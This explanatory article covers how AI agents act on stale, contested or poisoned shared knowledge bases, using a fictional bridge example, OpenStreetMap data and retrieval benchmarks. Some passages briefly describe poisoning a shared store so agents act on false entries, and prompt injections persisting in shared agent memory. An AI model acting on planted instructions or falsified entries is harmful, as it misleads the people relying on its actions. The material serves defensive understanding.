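# AI agents acting on stale, contested or poisoned shared knowledge bases

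## How AI agents come to rely on knowledge that others maintain

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as searching, running other software, sending messages or placing orders. Some of the knowledge it acts on is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The agent looks up the rest while it works, very often in a shared knowledge base, which is a store of statements about the world that many parties read and that someone other than the reader can change. Open maps and wikis are familiar examples. A company's folder of procedures also counts if people other than the agent's operator write the procedures.

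*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, traces the use of external stores from neural networks in the mid-2010s to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a 2020 design that joined a language model to a document search. An external store lets an agent use new knowledge without retraining. When a road closes, for example, somebody edits the map, and every agent that consults it afterwards can act on the change. But this depends on somebody editing the map, and the agent's builder usually has no say in when or how well they do it.

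The running example is a delivery agent with a parcel to take by van to an address across a river. The shortest route runs over Mill Bridge, which the map shows as open. In one version, the bridge has closed since the last edit. In another, two editors disagree about whether vans may cross. In a third, someone has falsified the entry.

Mill Bridge is invented, but human drivers have come across bridges like it. *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge* (Schoenbaum, 2023) reported on a lawsuit over the death of Philip Paxson, who drove off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, in September 2022. His family alleges that Google Maps sent him there, that the bridge had collapsed nine years earlier, and that a resident had reported the error through the app in September 2020. In 2024, three men died in Uttar Pradesh, India, when their car went off a bridge that had partly collapsed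 in floods. The BBC's *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps* reported that police believed Google Maps had chosen the route. Local people knew about the damage and avoided the bridge.

Getting local knowledge onto the map takes a good deal of work. In the AI Incident Database's *Report 4367* (2024), a copy of the BBC article, former Google Maps employee Ashish Nair describes the process. Users and governments send in reports, and staff deal first with those about heavy traffic or from the authorities. An operator then looks for confirmation in satellite images, street photographs or official notices before changing the map.

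### What a map entry contains

OpenStreetMap (OSM) is a free world map database that anyone with an account can edit and whose full edit history is public. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Elements* page defines its three types of object. A node is a point with a latitude and a longitude. A way is an ordered list of up to 2,000 nodes and represents a line, such as a road, or the outline of an area. A relation is a list of other objects with roles, and can represent a bus route or a ban on turning from one street into another. Objects get their meaning from tags, which are pairs of a free-text key and value.

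*OSM Data Structure*, a Heidelberg University course page, shows a real OpenStreetMap node in full. Node 4540889804 is at 49.4184793 north and 8.6756824 east, and its tags include a name (Heidelberg Institute for Geoinformation Technology), office=research and wheelchair=yes. The node's data also includes its version number (6), the name of its last editor, and the changeset number and time of the last edit, which was made on 14 September 2019.

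Mill Bridge would be a short way with tags such as highway=residential and bridge=yes. A closure might appear as access=no. There is usually no tag for "open", since routing software treats an ordinary road as passable unless a tag restricts it. So a closed bridge can still appear open because nobody has edited its entry for years.

A changeset is a group of OpenStreetMap edits that one user uploads in one session. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Changeset* page, it can currently contain up to 10,000 objects and stay open for up to 24 hours. Most changesets carry a comment on the purpose of the edits, some name a source such as aerial imagery, and other mappers can question the edits in a public discussion. *OVID* (Tempelmeier and Demidova, 2021), a paper on detecting map vandalism, defines an edit as e = ⟨o, op, ver, t⟩, where o is the object, op is create, modify or delete, ver is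 the new version number and t is the time. It defines a changeset as c = ⟨E, t, u, co⟩, where E is a set of edits, t is the time, u is the user and co is the comment. Together these records give an entry its provenance, meaning who stated something, when, and on what evidence, although the evidence is often the least documented part.

Topf (2022) explains in *Evolution of the OSM Data Model* that the database never discards an old version, and even a deletion only adds a new version with a flag that hides the object. But this history is easy to misread. The edit time applies to the whole object, so when a mapper corrects the Heidelberg institute's web address, the node gets a new date even if its wheelchair=yes tag is old. An edit time also doesn't prove that anyone looked at the place that day. A way stores references to its nodes, so moving a node changes the shape of a road but not the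 road's own version number. Topf describes this problem for software that processes updates, and an agent that checks only the version number of Mill Bridge would miss such a move.

### From a document to an action

Suppose the delivery agent also searches a collection of local road notices, one of which contains the sentence "Mill Bridge is open to vans." A collection that an AI system searches before it answers or acts is called a retrieval corpus.

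Before any question arrives, software cuts each document into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar lists. An index stores the lists for fast search. When the agent sends a query about whether a van can cross Mill Bridge, a component called the retriever embeds the query in the same way, scores each passage by how similar its list is to the query's, and returns the k highest-scoring passages. A common score is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results.

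Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the question is (0.9, 0.1), the sentence that the bridge is open is (0.8, 0.3), a later notice that it is closed is (0.8, 0.2), and a page on parcel rates is (0.1, 0.9). The scores are 0.75, 0.74 and 0.18. The search correctly ranks both sentences about the bridge far above the parcel rates. But if k is 1, it returns only the older sentence, which scores 0.01 higher, because the score measures only similarity to the question and not which sentence is true.

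The top passages then go into the prompt of a language model, called the reader, which uses them to produce an answer or a command. For example, the reader might send the dispatch software a route over the bridge, and the van leaves.

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, used a realistic version of this pipeline. For most of their 458 questions, they took the top ten Google results, cut each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and kept the window whose embedding had the highest dot product with the question. They used text from the pages because the short snippets in search results often lacked the context that explains a disagreement. For a question about when Toyota "first came", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and only the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history.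 Even a 512-token window may leave out the date at the top of the page or the correction at the bottom. The index is also a copy, so it can still contain text that is gone from the source.

Agents that use maps often call a routing program instead. *Flexible Keyword-Aware Top-k Route Search* (2025) describes an agent in which the language model recognises a route request, has the agent fetch the list of place categories from the dataset, calls a search algorithm that returns the k best routes, and puts the result into readable form. *OPENPATH* (2026), a trip planner, similarly uses language models to interpret the traveller's wishes and classical algorithms to compute over curated data. This keeps the language model from inventing roads, but the model may receive only a finished route with a travel time, and never the entry for Mill Bridge. Any reason to doubt the entry then has to come from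 the routing software or from a separate look at the map.

### Agent memory, outside documents and model weights

Agents also write statements to a memory, for their own later use or for other agents. An agent memory can take the same technical form as a retrieval corpus. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) lists vector indexes and plain text records among the forms of memory. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), classical RAG draws on a source that others maintain, while a memory develops from the agent's own activity as the agent forms new entries from what it has seen and done, merges or discards entries, and retrieves them. The same survey also notes that this distinction has blurred as retrieval systems have become more dynamic.

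When agents share stored records, it becomes even harder to separate an agent's own memory from knowledge that others maintain. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) proposes a common repository in which a population of agents stores records of past task runs for others to retrieve. Other agents wrote most of what any one agent finds there. If one delivery agent notes that Mill Bridge is open, fifty others may read the note without knowing whether the first agent crossed the bridge or copied the information from a map. Attacks can also persist in a shared repository. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) points out that when an agent writes to memory automatically, a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in text that the agent reads) can last beyond the session in which it arrived.

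*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) has a formula that helps to separate all this from faults in training data. Slightly simplified, an agent's output y at one step is

y ~ f_θ(o ⊕ ψ(M; q)),

where θ stands for the model's weights, o for what the agent currently observes, M for the memory, ψ(M; q) for what a query q retrieves from it, and ⊕ for putting the two together in the prompt. An outside corpus can take the place of M. If the entry in M is wrong, correcting it changes what the next query returns, and θ plays no part. If the training text predated the closure and θ itself favours the answer "open", no edit to the map will alter θ. The faults at issue here are those in M or in the outside corpus, at the moment of use.

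It can be hard to tell from outside whether an agent's error came from its data or from the model itself. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (Subramanian and Jain, 2026), a review of language models in mapping, imagines a system that sends flood relief along roads that do not exist. The cause could be an outdated map layer, or a model that made up a route despite having sound data. GPT-4V made up routes in all of about 25 trials in 2023, when Roberts and colleagues asked it to describe walking routes on OpenStreetMap images. Subramanian and Jain conclude that an investigator needs a log of what the model queried as well as what it reported. Without that log, an auditor cannot tell whether to correct the map or replace the model.

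### Three faults that can produce the same sentence

A stale entry was true when written but no longer is. An entry is contested when editors or sources persistently disagree about its correct value. A poisoned entry is a false entry that someone planted to change what an AI system says or does after reading it.

In the stale version of the Mill Bridge example, a mapper recorded the bridge correctly, but a flood damaged it last week and nobody has edited the entry since. In the contested version, one mapper adds access=no because of a "private" sign at the bridge, and another removes the tag because they think the sign has no legal force. The removal is a revert, an edit that undoes an earlier edit, and if the two mappers keep reverting each other, they are in an edit war. OSM's server rejects uploads based on an outdated version, which stops mappers from overwriting each other by accident,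 but it doesn't prevent edit wars because either mapper can download the current version and change it back. During an edit war, whether an agent sees the tag depends on when it reads the entry.

In the third version, the bridge is closed, and a rival carrier deletes the closure tag so that the agent's vans run into a dead end. If a bored teenager had deleted the tag to annoy everybody, the edit would be vandalism, which means knowingly making a shared knowledge base wrong or offensive, regardless of who reads it. The two edits could be identical, because the definitions depend on the editor's purpose, which the database has no field for. Honest mistakes and software errors form a fourth group, in which the information is false from the start but nobody intended it to be.

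All of these can lead to the sentence "Mill Bridge is open to vans." They can also produce the opposite error, in which a usable road is reported as hazardous or closed. Google Maps normally lets a user's report of a road hazard expire if nobody confirms it, but McNeal (2026), in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*, described a glitch that kept such reports on the map for hours or days too long. Loupia (2026), in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, reported that the app had shown the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open. The diverted traffic filled a single-track road, and residents of three villages could not get out. An agent can therefore cause harm if it assumes that believing a reported closure is always safe.

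Different causes of conflict call for different responses. Cattan and colleagues propose that a model should prefer the newer information when sources are out of date, report both sides neutrally when opinions conflict, and disregard a source that is wrong. In their collection, annotators found 62 questions with outdated sources, 115 with conflicting opinions and only 5 with misinformation, which includes honest errors as well as lies. They suspect that search engines filter out much of the worst material, and they warn that their choice of questions shaped the proportions. A false statement can look ordinary, as in their example of a page that gave the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break* as 30 May 2017, which was the date of the last episode.

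Models still have difficulty identifying why sources disagree, even when they have several to compare. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from Google's faster and cheaper line, on 406 questions, each with about nine search results. The model had to label each set of results as having no conflict, complementary answers, conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation, and it chose correctly 70.0% of the time. A second test used 96 questions on which the sources agreed, with one source rewritten to give a plausible wrong answer. The model labelled 52.1% of these cases as misinformation. In about 20% it noticed a disagreement but attributed it to another cause, and in 28% it reported no conflict.

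When Khatri and colleagues removed all publication dates, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, a difference well within chance. They infer that models recognise old pages by their content, such as the word "former" or conflicting values. The sentence "Mill Bridge is open to vans" contains no such word, and a reader that receives only this sentence has no second value to compare it with.

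### How far the lessons of maps carry over

OSM has been running since 2004, and Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into OpenStreetMap Research Since its Inception (2008–2024)*, counted 1,926 academic publications about it up to June 2024, covering data quality, contributors and vandalism, among other topics. OSM's record is useful to people who build or audit agents for two reasons. First, its history is public, so a researcher can reconstruct what the map showed on a given day, how long an error lasted and who removed it. Tempelmeier and Demidova, for instance, collected examples of vandalism by searching six years of changesets for reverts whose comments mentioned it, then finding the edits those reverts had undone. Second, the map describes physical places, so if two editors disagree about whether Mill Bridge is standing, a third can go and look.

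Many documents don't record who wrote them or when they changed. A web page may change without trace, and a PDF in a company folder may have no known author or dated versions. OpenStreetMap gives a bridge an identification number that normally stays the same from one version to the next, but if a document collection contains two notices about that bridge, a program has to work out that they concern the same one. Some statements also can't be checked by visiting a site. Whoever sets a refund policy decides whether it applies, and the collection of questions built by Cattan and colleagues includes whether humans are fundamentally good or evil.

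Attacks through planted documents also differ from attacks on map data. A planted document can run to pages, and the language model that reads it may follow instructions in it. A value in an OpenStreetMap tag has at most 255 characters, and routing software handles it as data. Most research on map vandalism concerns edits aimed at people or at games such as Pokémon Go, whose players added false features to gain an advantage.

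Even when an agent uses maps, it may not be able to see their edit history. Third-party OSM extracts can omit version numbers and edit times, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki. Google Maps, the app in all the incidents above, publishes no comparable edit history. A method that relies on past versions is therefore easy to apply to a wiki, which keeps them, but can hardly be used on a folder of undated PDFs.

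## Measuring how far a source lags behind the world

The lag of a source is the time between a change in the world and the matching change in the source. If Mill Bridge closes on a Monday and a mapper adds the closure on Friday, the lag is four days, and an agent that reads the map in between gets a stale entry. For road maps in much of the world, lag has become a bigger problem than missing roads. *Updating Street Maps using Changes Detected in Satellite Imagery* (2021) cites a 2015 comparison in which OpenStreetMap (OSM) contained more road than the CIA World Factbook estimated for 154 of 233 countries and territories. The United States alone adds about 30,000 kilometres of road a year.

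Researchers measure lag in two ways. Extrinsic measurement compares the source with outside records that date each change, which gives the lag in days. Intrinsic measurement uses only the source's own edit history, so it works wherever that history is public, but it can only identify entries that may be out of date.

### Comparing the map with dated records

Official records often show which roads exist now but not when each one opened, so they can't be used to measure lag. But Florida's Department of Transportation publishes completion dates for state-funded highway projects. Juhász (2021), in *Towards understanding the temporal accuracy of OpenStreetMap*, compared those dates with OpenStreetMap's edit history.

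The study covered projects finished between 15 May 2016 and 1 April 2021 that created a road, ramp or roundabout or widened an existing road. For each project, a program searched the map changes near the site, a week at a time from the completion date, until it found a relevant edit or reached the present. Juhász checked the matches by hand. In one case, builders finished a roundabout on Wakulla Springs Road on 3 July 2019, and a mapper added it just over a year later, on 13 July 2020.

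| | New roads and roundabouts | Road widenings |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 23 | 44 |
| Still missing from OSM | 3 | 23 |
| Mean lag of the others | 133 days | 158 days |
| Median lag of the others | 45 days | 147 days |
| Standard deviation | 262 days | 388 days |

Half of the new roads that were mapped appeared within 45 days, but a few took much longer, so the mean is about three times the median. Several projects of both types appeared on the map before their official completion date. Juhász suggests that drivers were already using these roads while crews were still at work.

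The averages leave out the projects that nobody had mapped, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. A missing project's lag will be at least the time that has already passed since it was finished. The effect is probably small for the new roads, since the three missing ones had opened only in October 2020. It is much larger for the widenings, more than half of which were missing. For example, if the 23 missing widenings had been finished for two years on average, the mean for all 44 projects would be about 457 days instead of 158, even if mappers added the missing ones the next day.

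Statisticians handle such cases with survival analysis, which counts each project for as long as it could be observed. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For example, mappers might add four of ten projects within 100 days, leaving 60% missing. Two of the remaining six were finished only 100 days ago, so they drop out of the calculation at this point. Mappers add one of the other four in the next 100 days, so 75% of that group is still missing. The estimated share still missing after 200 days is therefore 0.60 × 0.75, or 45%.

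The Florida figures offer little direct evidence about Mill Bridge, because Juhász measured additions and widenings on state-funded roads, left out bridge repairs, and did not study closures. Still, the gap between the two columns suggests that mappers may be slower to fix an entry that looks complete. A driver on a new road that the map lacks will see the error at once, while a missing lane rarely bothers anyone. The entry for a closed bridge often looks complete too.

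Outside records can also be older than the map. Minghini and Frassinelli (2019), in *OpenStreetMap history for intrinsic quality assessment*, write that official map data usually takes years to update, and that OSM most often surpasses it in currency. Aerial photographs can also serve as an outside record. Niroshan and Carswell (2024), in *ML Updates for OpenStreetMap*, describe a 2020 system by Albrecht and colleagues that compared aerial images with the map to produce a heat map of outdated regions, although the map images used to train it were three months behind. A photograph shows only that a change happened before it was taken, and a bridge closed by a sign looks the same from the air as an open one.

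### Reading the source's own history

Most places have no equivalent of Florida's list, but Minghini and Frassinelli's web tool, "Is OSM up-to-date?", needs only the map's history. The user picks an area, and the tool colours each object from red (worst) to blue (best) on one of five measures: date of first edit, date of last edit, number of versions, number of different editors, and frequency of update, which is the number of versions divided by the object's age. In July 2021 the tool moved to a faster data service, which let it analyse wider areas, according to *How to become ohsome part 13* from the Heidelberg Institute for Geoinformation Technology (HeiGIT).

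The colours are based on the idea that an object many people have edited recently has had more chances to be corrected. The outline of the Louvre had 119 versions when Minghini and Frassinelli looked. But they warn that the colours are only relative indications. A house number edited only once, ten years ago, may still be right because house numbers rarely change, while a frequently edited shop may be wrong because shops change so often.

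An object's history can also differ from the history of the place it represents, because OSM's identification numbers refer to objects in the database. The Louvre as a whole once had a different number from the one it had in 2019. Many buildings around Buckingham Palace had recent creation dates, possibly because mappers had split old blocks into separate buildings. If a mapper deletes Mill Bridge and redraws it more neatly, the new object gets a new creation date, even if the mapper copied the old tags without checking any of them.

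HeiGIT's "currentness" indicator tries to account for how quickly different things change. An earlier version rated roads in Haiti by the share that mappers had edited in the past year, which would make a stable road network look neglected. HeiGIT's *Version 1.0 of the ohsome quality API and ohsome dashboard* introduced a version that sorts features into up-to-date, in-between and out-of-date, with separate time thresholds for each topic. For example, the shape of a road may still be right four years after the last edit, but a supermarket's opening hours are probably out of date by then. HeiGIT has since moved these calculations to a new database, which makes them faster and possible at a larger scale, according to its *Moving to ohsomeDB*.

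Humanitarian organisations can now get the results as country reports, which HeiGIT refreshes about every three months. HeiGIT's *Introducing ohsome quality API country reports for OpenStreetMap data quality* lists roads and buildings as the topics so far and mentions bridges as a possible addition. The reports summarise whole grid cells, so the delivery agent's builder could use them to identify a district that needs caution, but not to check whether Mill Bridge is open.

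Districts differ a great deal in how recently their map data was edited, even within one rich and well-mapped region. In *Data coverage, richness, and quality of OpenStreetMap for special interest tags*, Weigell (2023) calculated the time since the last OpenStreetMap edit for each of 20,393 wayside crosses in Bavaria. The median was about three years in Oberbayern and close to eight in Mittelfranken and the Oberpfalz. Post boxes showed the same regional pattern, which suggests that the difference comes from the mappers rather than the crosses. Oberbayern also had the most contributors to the crosses, 608 compared with 117 in Mittelfranken.

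A stone cross can easily stand unchanged for a century, so a median age of eight years does not mean that half the entries are wrong. Adding new crosses lowers the median age without making any old entry more reliable, so mappers may not have re-checked old entries even where the median is three years. In each district, between 65% and 80% of the entries had never changed since somebody first added them.

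### When somebody last checked

A mapper who walks past Mill Bridge and finds it open, as the map shows, has confirmed the entry but has nothing to edit. In OSM, mappers can't renew an object's edit date without moving the object or changing a tag, so an entry that somebody confirmed yesterday can look ten years old.

Mappers have worked around this by putting the date of the check in a tag. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:survey:date* defines one such tag as the date when someone last surveyed or verified the feature in person. Other tags date the check of a single property. In *Check for check_date:xxxx if tag xxxx is updated*, a request for a new warning in the map editor JOSM, the user mnalis gives the example of a road surface that was gravel a few years ago. A mapper who finds that it is still gravel can add check_date:surface=2023-03-14 and leave the surface tag unchanged. *Key:check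 date:poi*, also on the wiki, describes a tag that records when a surveyor checked a stretch of street for every object of a certain type, which can include finding none.

For an agent, a survey date is much better evidence than an edit date if it covers the right fact. StreetComplete, a phone app that asks mappers questions about nearby places, adds a general check date only when someone answers "Is this still here?", according to the forum discussion *Should StreetComplete expand its use of check_date?*. The navigation app CoMaps displays that date as "Existence confirmed X weeks ago". A shop can still exist but have new opening hours, so the agent needs check_date:opening_hours before it sends a parcel there at six in the evening.

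Check dates can also become outdated. If another mapper changes gravel to asphalt and forgets to update the check date, the date will refer to a check of the old surface. An agent can detect this by looking in the object's version history for when the surface value last changed. If that is later than the check date, nobody has recorded a check of the present value.

### From an age to a probability

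Once the agent knows when somebody last confirmed a fact, it still needs to know how fast such facts change. The simplest model assumes that a fact has the same chance of changing in every short stretch of time, however long it has already lasted. Divide t years into n equal parts. The chance of a change in each part is about rate × t/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − rate × t/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−rate × t), and so

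P(changed) = 1 − exp(−rate × time).

Suppose, for illustration, that a shop's opening hours change at a rate of 0.15 a year, or about once every seven years on average. If someone last confirmed the hours four years ago, the probability that they have changed since is 1 − exp(−0.6), or 45%. If the course of a road changes at a rate of 0.01 a year, the probability over the same period is only 4%. A single age limit for a whole map therefore makes little sense. The formula gives the probability of at least one change, which can be higher than the probability that the entry is wrong now, because a change may be reversed, as when a bridge closes and reopens.

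The best way to estimate a rate is to go back and look. If n facts were all true t years ago and k of them have changed, then

rate = −ln(1 − k/n) / t.

If a builder re-checks 200 shops after two years and finds new hours at 52, the estimated rate of change is −ln(0.74)/2, or about 0.15 a year. With that sample size, rates from 0.11 to 0.19 are plausible. Counting edits in the map's history takes less work but is less reliable, because it misses changes that nobody mapped and includes corrections to entries that were wrong from the start.

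Local knowledge can give a rough figure when nobody has done a re-check. Cohan (2009) estimated in *Proposal:Last checked*, an early and unsuccessful proposal for a check-date tag, that 10–20% of local restaurants changed their name or cuisine within a year, which corresponds to rates of about 0.11 to 0.22 per year. In 2020 the developer of StreetComplete collected similar estimates from mappers in several countries. Westnordost's resulting *Proposed Resurvey Intervals* suggested re-checking construction sites after six months, businesses after one year, things that minor works can alter after two years, and things that only major works alter after eight.

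Westnordost aimed for entries to be right 75% of the time. If something changes about every 16 years and mappers check it every eight, its entry is four years old on average, a quarter of the time between changes, so about a quarter of such entries would be out of date. The exponential model gives a similar answer, with 79% right when averaged over the eight years. The intervals were meant to be about half the expected time to a change, so the one-year interval for businesses implies a rate of 0.5 changes a year. At that rate, the probability that the four-year-old opening hours have changed is 86%, not 45%. Both figures rest on guesses, so it is worth re-checking a sample before relying on either.

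### When a constant rate misleads

Several of the mappers who answered Westnordost said that young shops disappear much sooner than old ones. Suppose half the shops in a town change at a rate of 0.4 a year and the other half at 0.02. About 17% of all the shops change in the first year. After four years, most of the shops that have not changed belong to the stable half, so only about 8% of the remaining shops change in the fifth year. An agent that used a single rate calculated from new shops would greatly overestimate how often old ones change.

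Changes also come in bursts. Minh Nguyễn, a mapper, wrote that individual speed limits in Cincinnati rarely change, but that about once a decade a city or the whole state revises all of them together. A rate of 0.1 changes a year would be correct over a century, but it would give a badly wrong estimate of how many recorded limits are out of date on almost any particular day, because nearly all the old limits are right before the revision and nearly all are wrong after it. Nguyễn also described suburbs north of Dallas that seemed to spread over another county's worth of farmland every year.

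Disasters have the same effect in a few hours. A flood in the valley sharply raises the chance of closure for Mill Bridge and every other bridge on the river. An agent planning a detour over the next bridge cannot treat the two risks as independent. The safest course for its builder is to treat every entry in the flooded area as unconfirmed until someone has checked it after the flood, whatever probability the formula gives.

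Mappers may respond quickly to a disaster that attracts attention, but a small flood that damages one bridge may attract no mappers. After an earthquake struck Japan's Noto Peninsula in January 2024, the number of OpenStreetMap changesets nationwide nearly doubled for a month, to 30,228, with 1,536 people taking part (Seto, 2026, *Spatiotemporal Analysis of OpenStreetMap Editing Activities in Japan Using the OSMCha*).

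### Whether anybody would have corrected the entry

The 45% for opening hours assumes that the missing edit tells the agent nothing. This is reasonable if nobody looks after the entry, but if local mappers usually notice changes, four years without an edit suggest that nothing has changed. Let r be the rate at which the fact changes and c the rate at which mappers correct it after a change. If nobody has edited the entry for t years, the odds that it is stale are

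r/(c − r) × (1 − exp(−(c − r) × t)) to 1.

With r = 0.15 and mappers who take six months on average to record a change (c = 2), the probability that the four-year-old opening hours are out of date falls from 45% to about 7.5%. An agent therefore needs to know both the rate of change and the lag. It will distrust a well-kept map too much if it knows only the rate, and trust a neglected map far too much if it assumes prompt corrections.

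Seto's data suggest that a map can depend on a few people for its upkeep. The study covers all 740,038 changesets recorded in Japan from 2022 to 2025, made by 14,978 contributors. Of these contributors, 84.7% were active in only one of the four years and 2.9% in all four. The 15 most active made 16.3% of the changesets. If a shop mapped in 2022 changed hands in 2025, the person who mapped it had most likely stopped editing in Japan by then.

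The 84.7% probably exaggerates how quickly people give up, because someone who started in 2025 could not yet have been active in a second year, and someone who stopped in 2022 may have mapped for a decade before. Florida's missing roads present the same difficulty. Upkeep also shows signs of improving. Changesets that gave "survey" as their source rose from 16,952 in 2022 to 47,619 in 2025, and a review tool flags survey-based edits as suspicious less often than other edits.

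National totals cannot show whether anyone is watching a particular bridge. Ackland and Basiri (2026) point out in *From Missingness to Motivation* that volunteers choose what to map, so any given feature may never appear, and the gaps depend on where mappers live and what interests them. To estimate c, a builder needs to measure corrections in the district where the agent works and for the type of fact it uses. If that is impossible, the cautious choice is c = 0, which restores the original formula.

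### A procedure for any source

The builder starts with one kind of fact, such as bridge closures, because an average over a whole source hides important differences between kinds of fact. The builder then lists real changes and their dates using records from outside the source, such as the council's closure orders or the drivers' own logs. A list drawn from the source itself would leave out the changes the source has missed.

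For each change, the builder then finds the day the source first showed it. OSM and most wikis keep old versions, which makes this easy. For a folder of road notices without any history, the builder can save a copy every week and compare it with the last, which dates every later change to within a week. The same test is worth running through the agent's own search, since an index rebuilt once a month can add up to a month to the lag. If the source still doesn't show a change, the builder records the lag as at least the time since the change happened.

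Each entry also needs a date. The best is the date when someone surveyed that particular fact, the next best is the date its value last changed, and the third is a date in the document's text. A file's modification time is a poor substitute because copying or reformatting the file can reset it. With a date and a rate of change, the builder can store the probability that the entry is out of date next to it. Whether 45% is too high to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

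When a folder has no usable dates, the builder can check a random sample of its notices against the world, by telephone or on foot. If 6 of 60 notices are wrong, the folder's error rate is about 10%, and plausibly anywhere between 4% and 20%. If none are wrong, the rate could still be as high as 5%. The sample has to be random because people are most likely to correct the notices they use most. Checking the same 60 facts again six months later shows how many have changed, and the formula for k and n then gives a rate of change.

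## Choosing the current version among several stored ones

A date and a rate of change help an agent judge a single entry, but a store often contains two or more versions of the same fact. The delivery agent's road notices might include "Mill Bridge has a weight limit of 7.5 tonnes" from 2021 and "Mill Bridge has a weight limit of 3.5 tonnes" from 2025. The later notice supersedes, or replaces, the earlier one. A dispatcher who saw both notices with their dates would know which to follow, but a similarity search may return the 2021 notice first.

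### Why similarity search cannot find the newer value

As in the earlier example of the open and closed bridge, both notices match the question "What is the weight limit on Mill Bridge?" about equally well, and their scores don't show which is newer. The agent can't include the weight limit in its question, because that is what it wants to find out.

Comparing the two notices with each other doesn't help either. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured cosine similarity (the dot product of two embeddings after scaling both to length 1) for 98 pairs of statements. The average was 0.81 for pairs that contradicted each other and 0.80 for pairs that said the same thing in different words. Changing "1800 seconds" to "3600 seconds" alters one number, while a paraphrase can alter most of the sentence. Even at the best cut-off Yadav found for treating statements as duplicates,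 0.98, a third of the accepted pairs were not duplicates.

### StaleBench

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often this problem leads to an outdated result and how well the usual repairs work. The facts come from Wikidata, a free database that anyone can edit and that gives the years in which many of its facts held. Murshed selected 892 facts that had one value at a time and changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team or a company's owner. He used 424 of them to tune the systems and 468 to test them.

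A program used templates to turn each value into a sentence, then added the sentences to a store in chronological order. For the cyclist Peter Sagan, for example, a store might receive "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". The year was stored alongside each sentence but did not appear in it. The test question was which team Sagan currently plays for, and the correct answer was Wikidata's value for the final year.

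Plain similarity search returned an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions and the current one for 46.4%. BM25, a standard keyword search, returned an outdated version first for 59.2%. Most of the facts had two versions, so similarity search did about as well as choosing at random. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, similarity search put the current one first only 28.9% of the time.

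Murshed reports two main measures. Current@k is the share of questions for which the current version is among the top k results. Contamination@k is the share for which the top k results include both the current version and an outdated one. Here is how they work for the Mill Bridge question when k is 1 or 2:

| Top two results, in order | current@1 | current@2 | contamination@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
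| 3.5 tonnes (current), 7.5 tonnes (old) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 tonnes (old), 3.5 tonnes (current) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 tonnes (current), parcel rates | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7.5 tonnes (old), parcel rates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If these were the results for four questions, current@1 would be 50%, current@2 75% and contamination@2 50%. The last row has no contamination even though its only weight limit is wrong, because nothing in it contradicts the old value. A low contamination score is therefore a good result only if current@k is high.

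### Four repairs

| Policy | Current version first | Current and old versions both in top five | Statements stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 995 |
| Re-sort by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 995 |
| Weight by recency | 78.4% | 93.6% | 995 |
| Overwrite, matching by similarity | 85.9% | 13.7% | 513 |
| Overwrite, matching by name | 97.2% | 0.0% | 467 |
| Mark as invalid, matching by similarity | 82.1% | 12.6% | 995 |
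| Mark as invalid, matching by name | 97.2% | 0.0% | 995 |

**Re-sorting by date** is the simplest fix. The software takes the most similar results, in this case the top two, and puts the newest first. This works well when both versions of a fact are in the top two, but if a fact has four versions, the newest may be in third or fourth place. The current version came first for 96.7% of the facts with two versions and only 53.3% of those with more. Re-sorting more results brings in newer statements about other facts, so the right number of results depends on how many versions there are, which the builder usually doesn't know.

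**Weighting by recency** adds a bonus for newness to the similarity score. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) gives a typical formula:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age/h),

where h is the half-life, the time in which the bonus falls by half. With a half-life of 14 days, a six-week-old notice with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.67, and a two-week-old notice with a similarity of 0.88 scores 0.77, so the newer one wins. But if both notices are more than a year old, their bonuses are practically zero and the older one wins again, by 0.63 to 0.62. A note posted today about a different bridge, with a similarity of only 0.60, would beat them both with 0.72.

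The half-life should match how fast the fact changes. If a fact changes at a constant average rate of r times a year, the probability that it is unchanged halves every 0.69/r years, which is about 4.6 years for opening hours that change 0.15 times a year. According to *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026), the agent software OpenClaw uses 30 days, which would suit facts that change about eight times a year. Builders also need to check which date the software uses. The memory system in *MemX* (2026) calculates recency from when an entry was last retrieved, so an outdated weight limit that agents look up every day would always seem recent.

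**Overwriting** replaces the old version of a fact when a new one arrives. The software first checks whether the store already contains a statement about the same fact. One way to check is to find the most similar stored statement and treat it as the same fact if the similarity is above a threshold. In Murshed's test, this method made 482 replacements, 73 of which deleted a statement about a different fact. As a result, 26 facts disappeared from the store entirely.

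Matching by the subject's full name worked much better, but the test made this easy. Its 468 facts concerned 467 different subjects, so the name alone almost always identified the fact. A real store might contain the weight limit, width and opening status of Mill Bridge, and the software would then have to match the property as well as the name.

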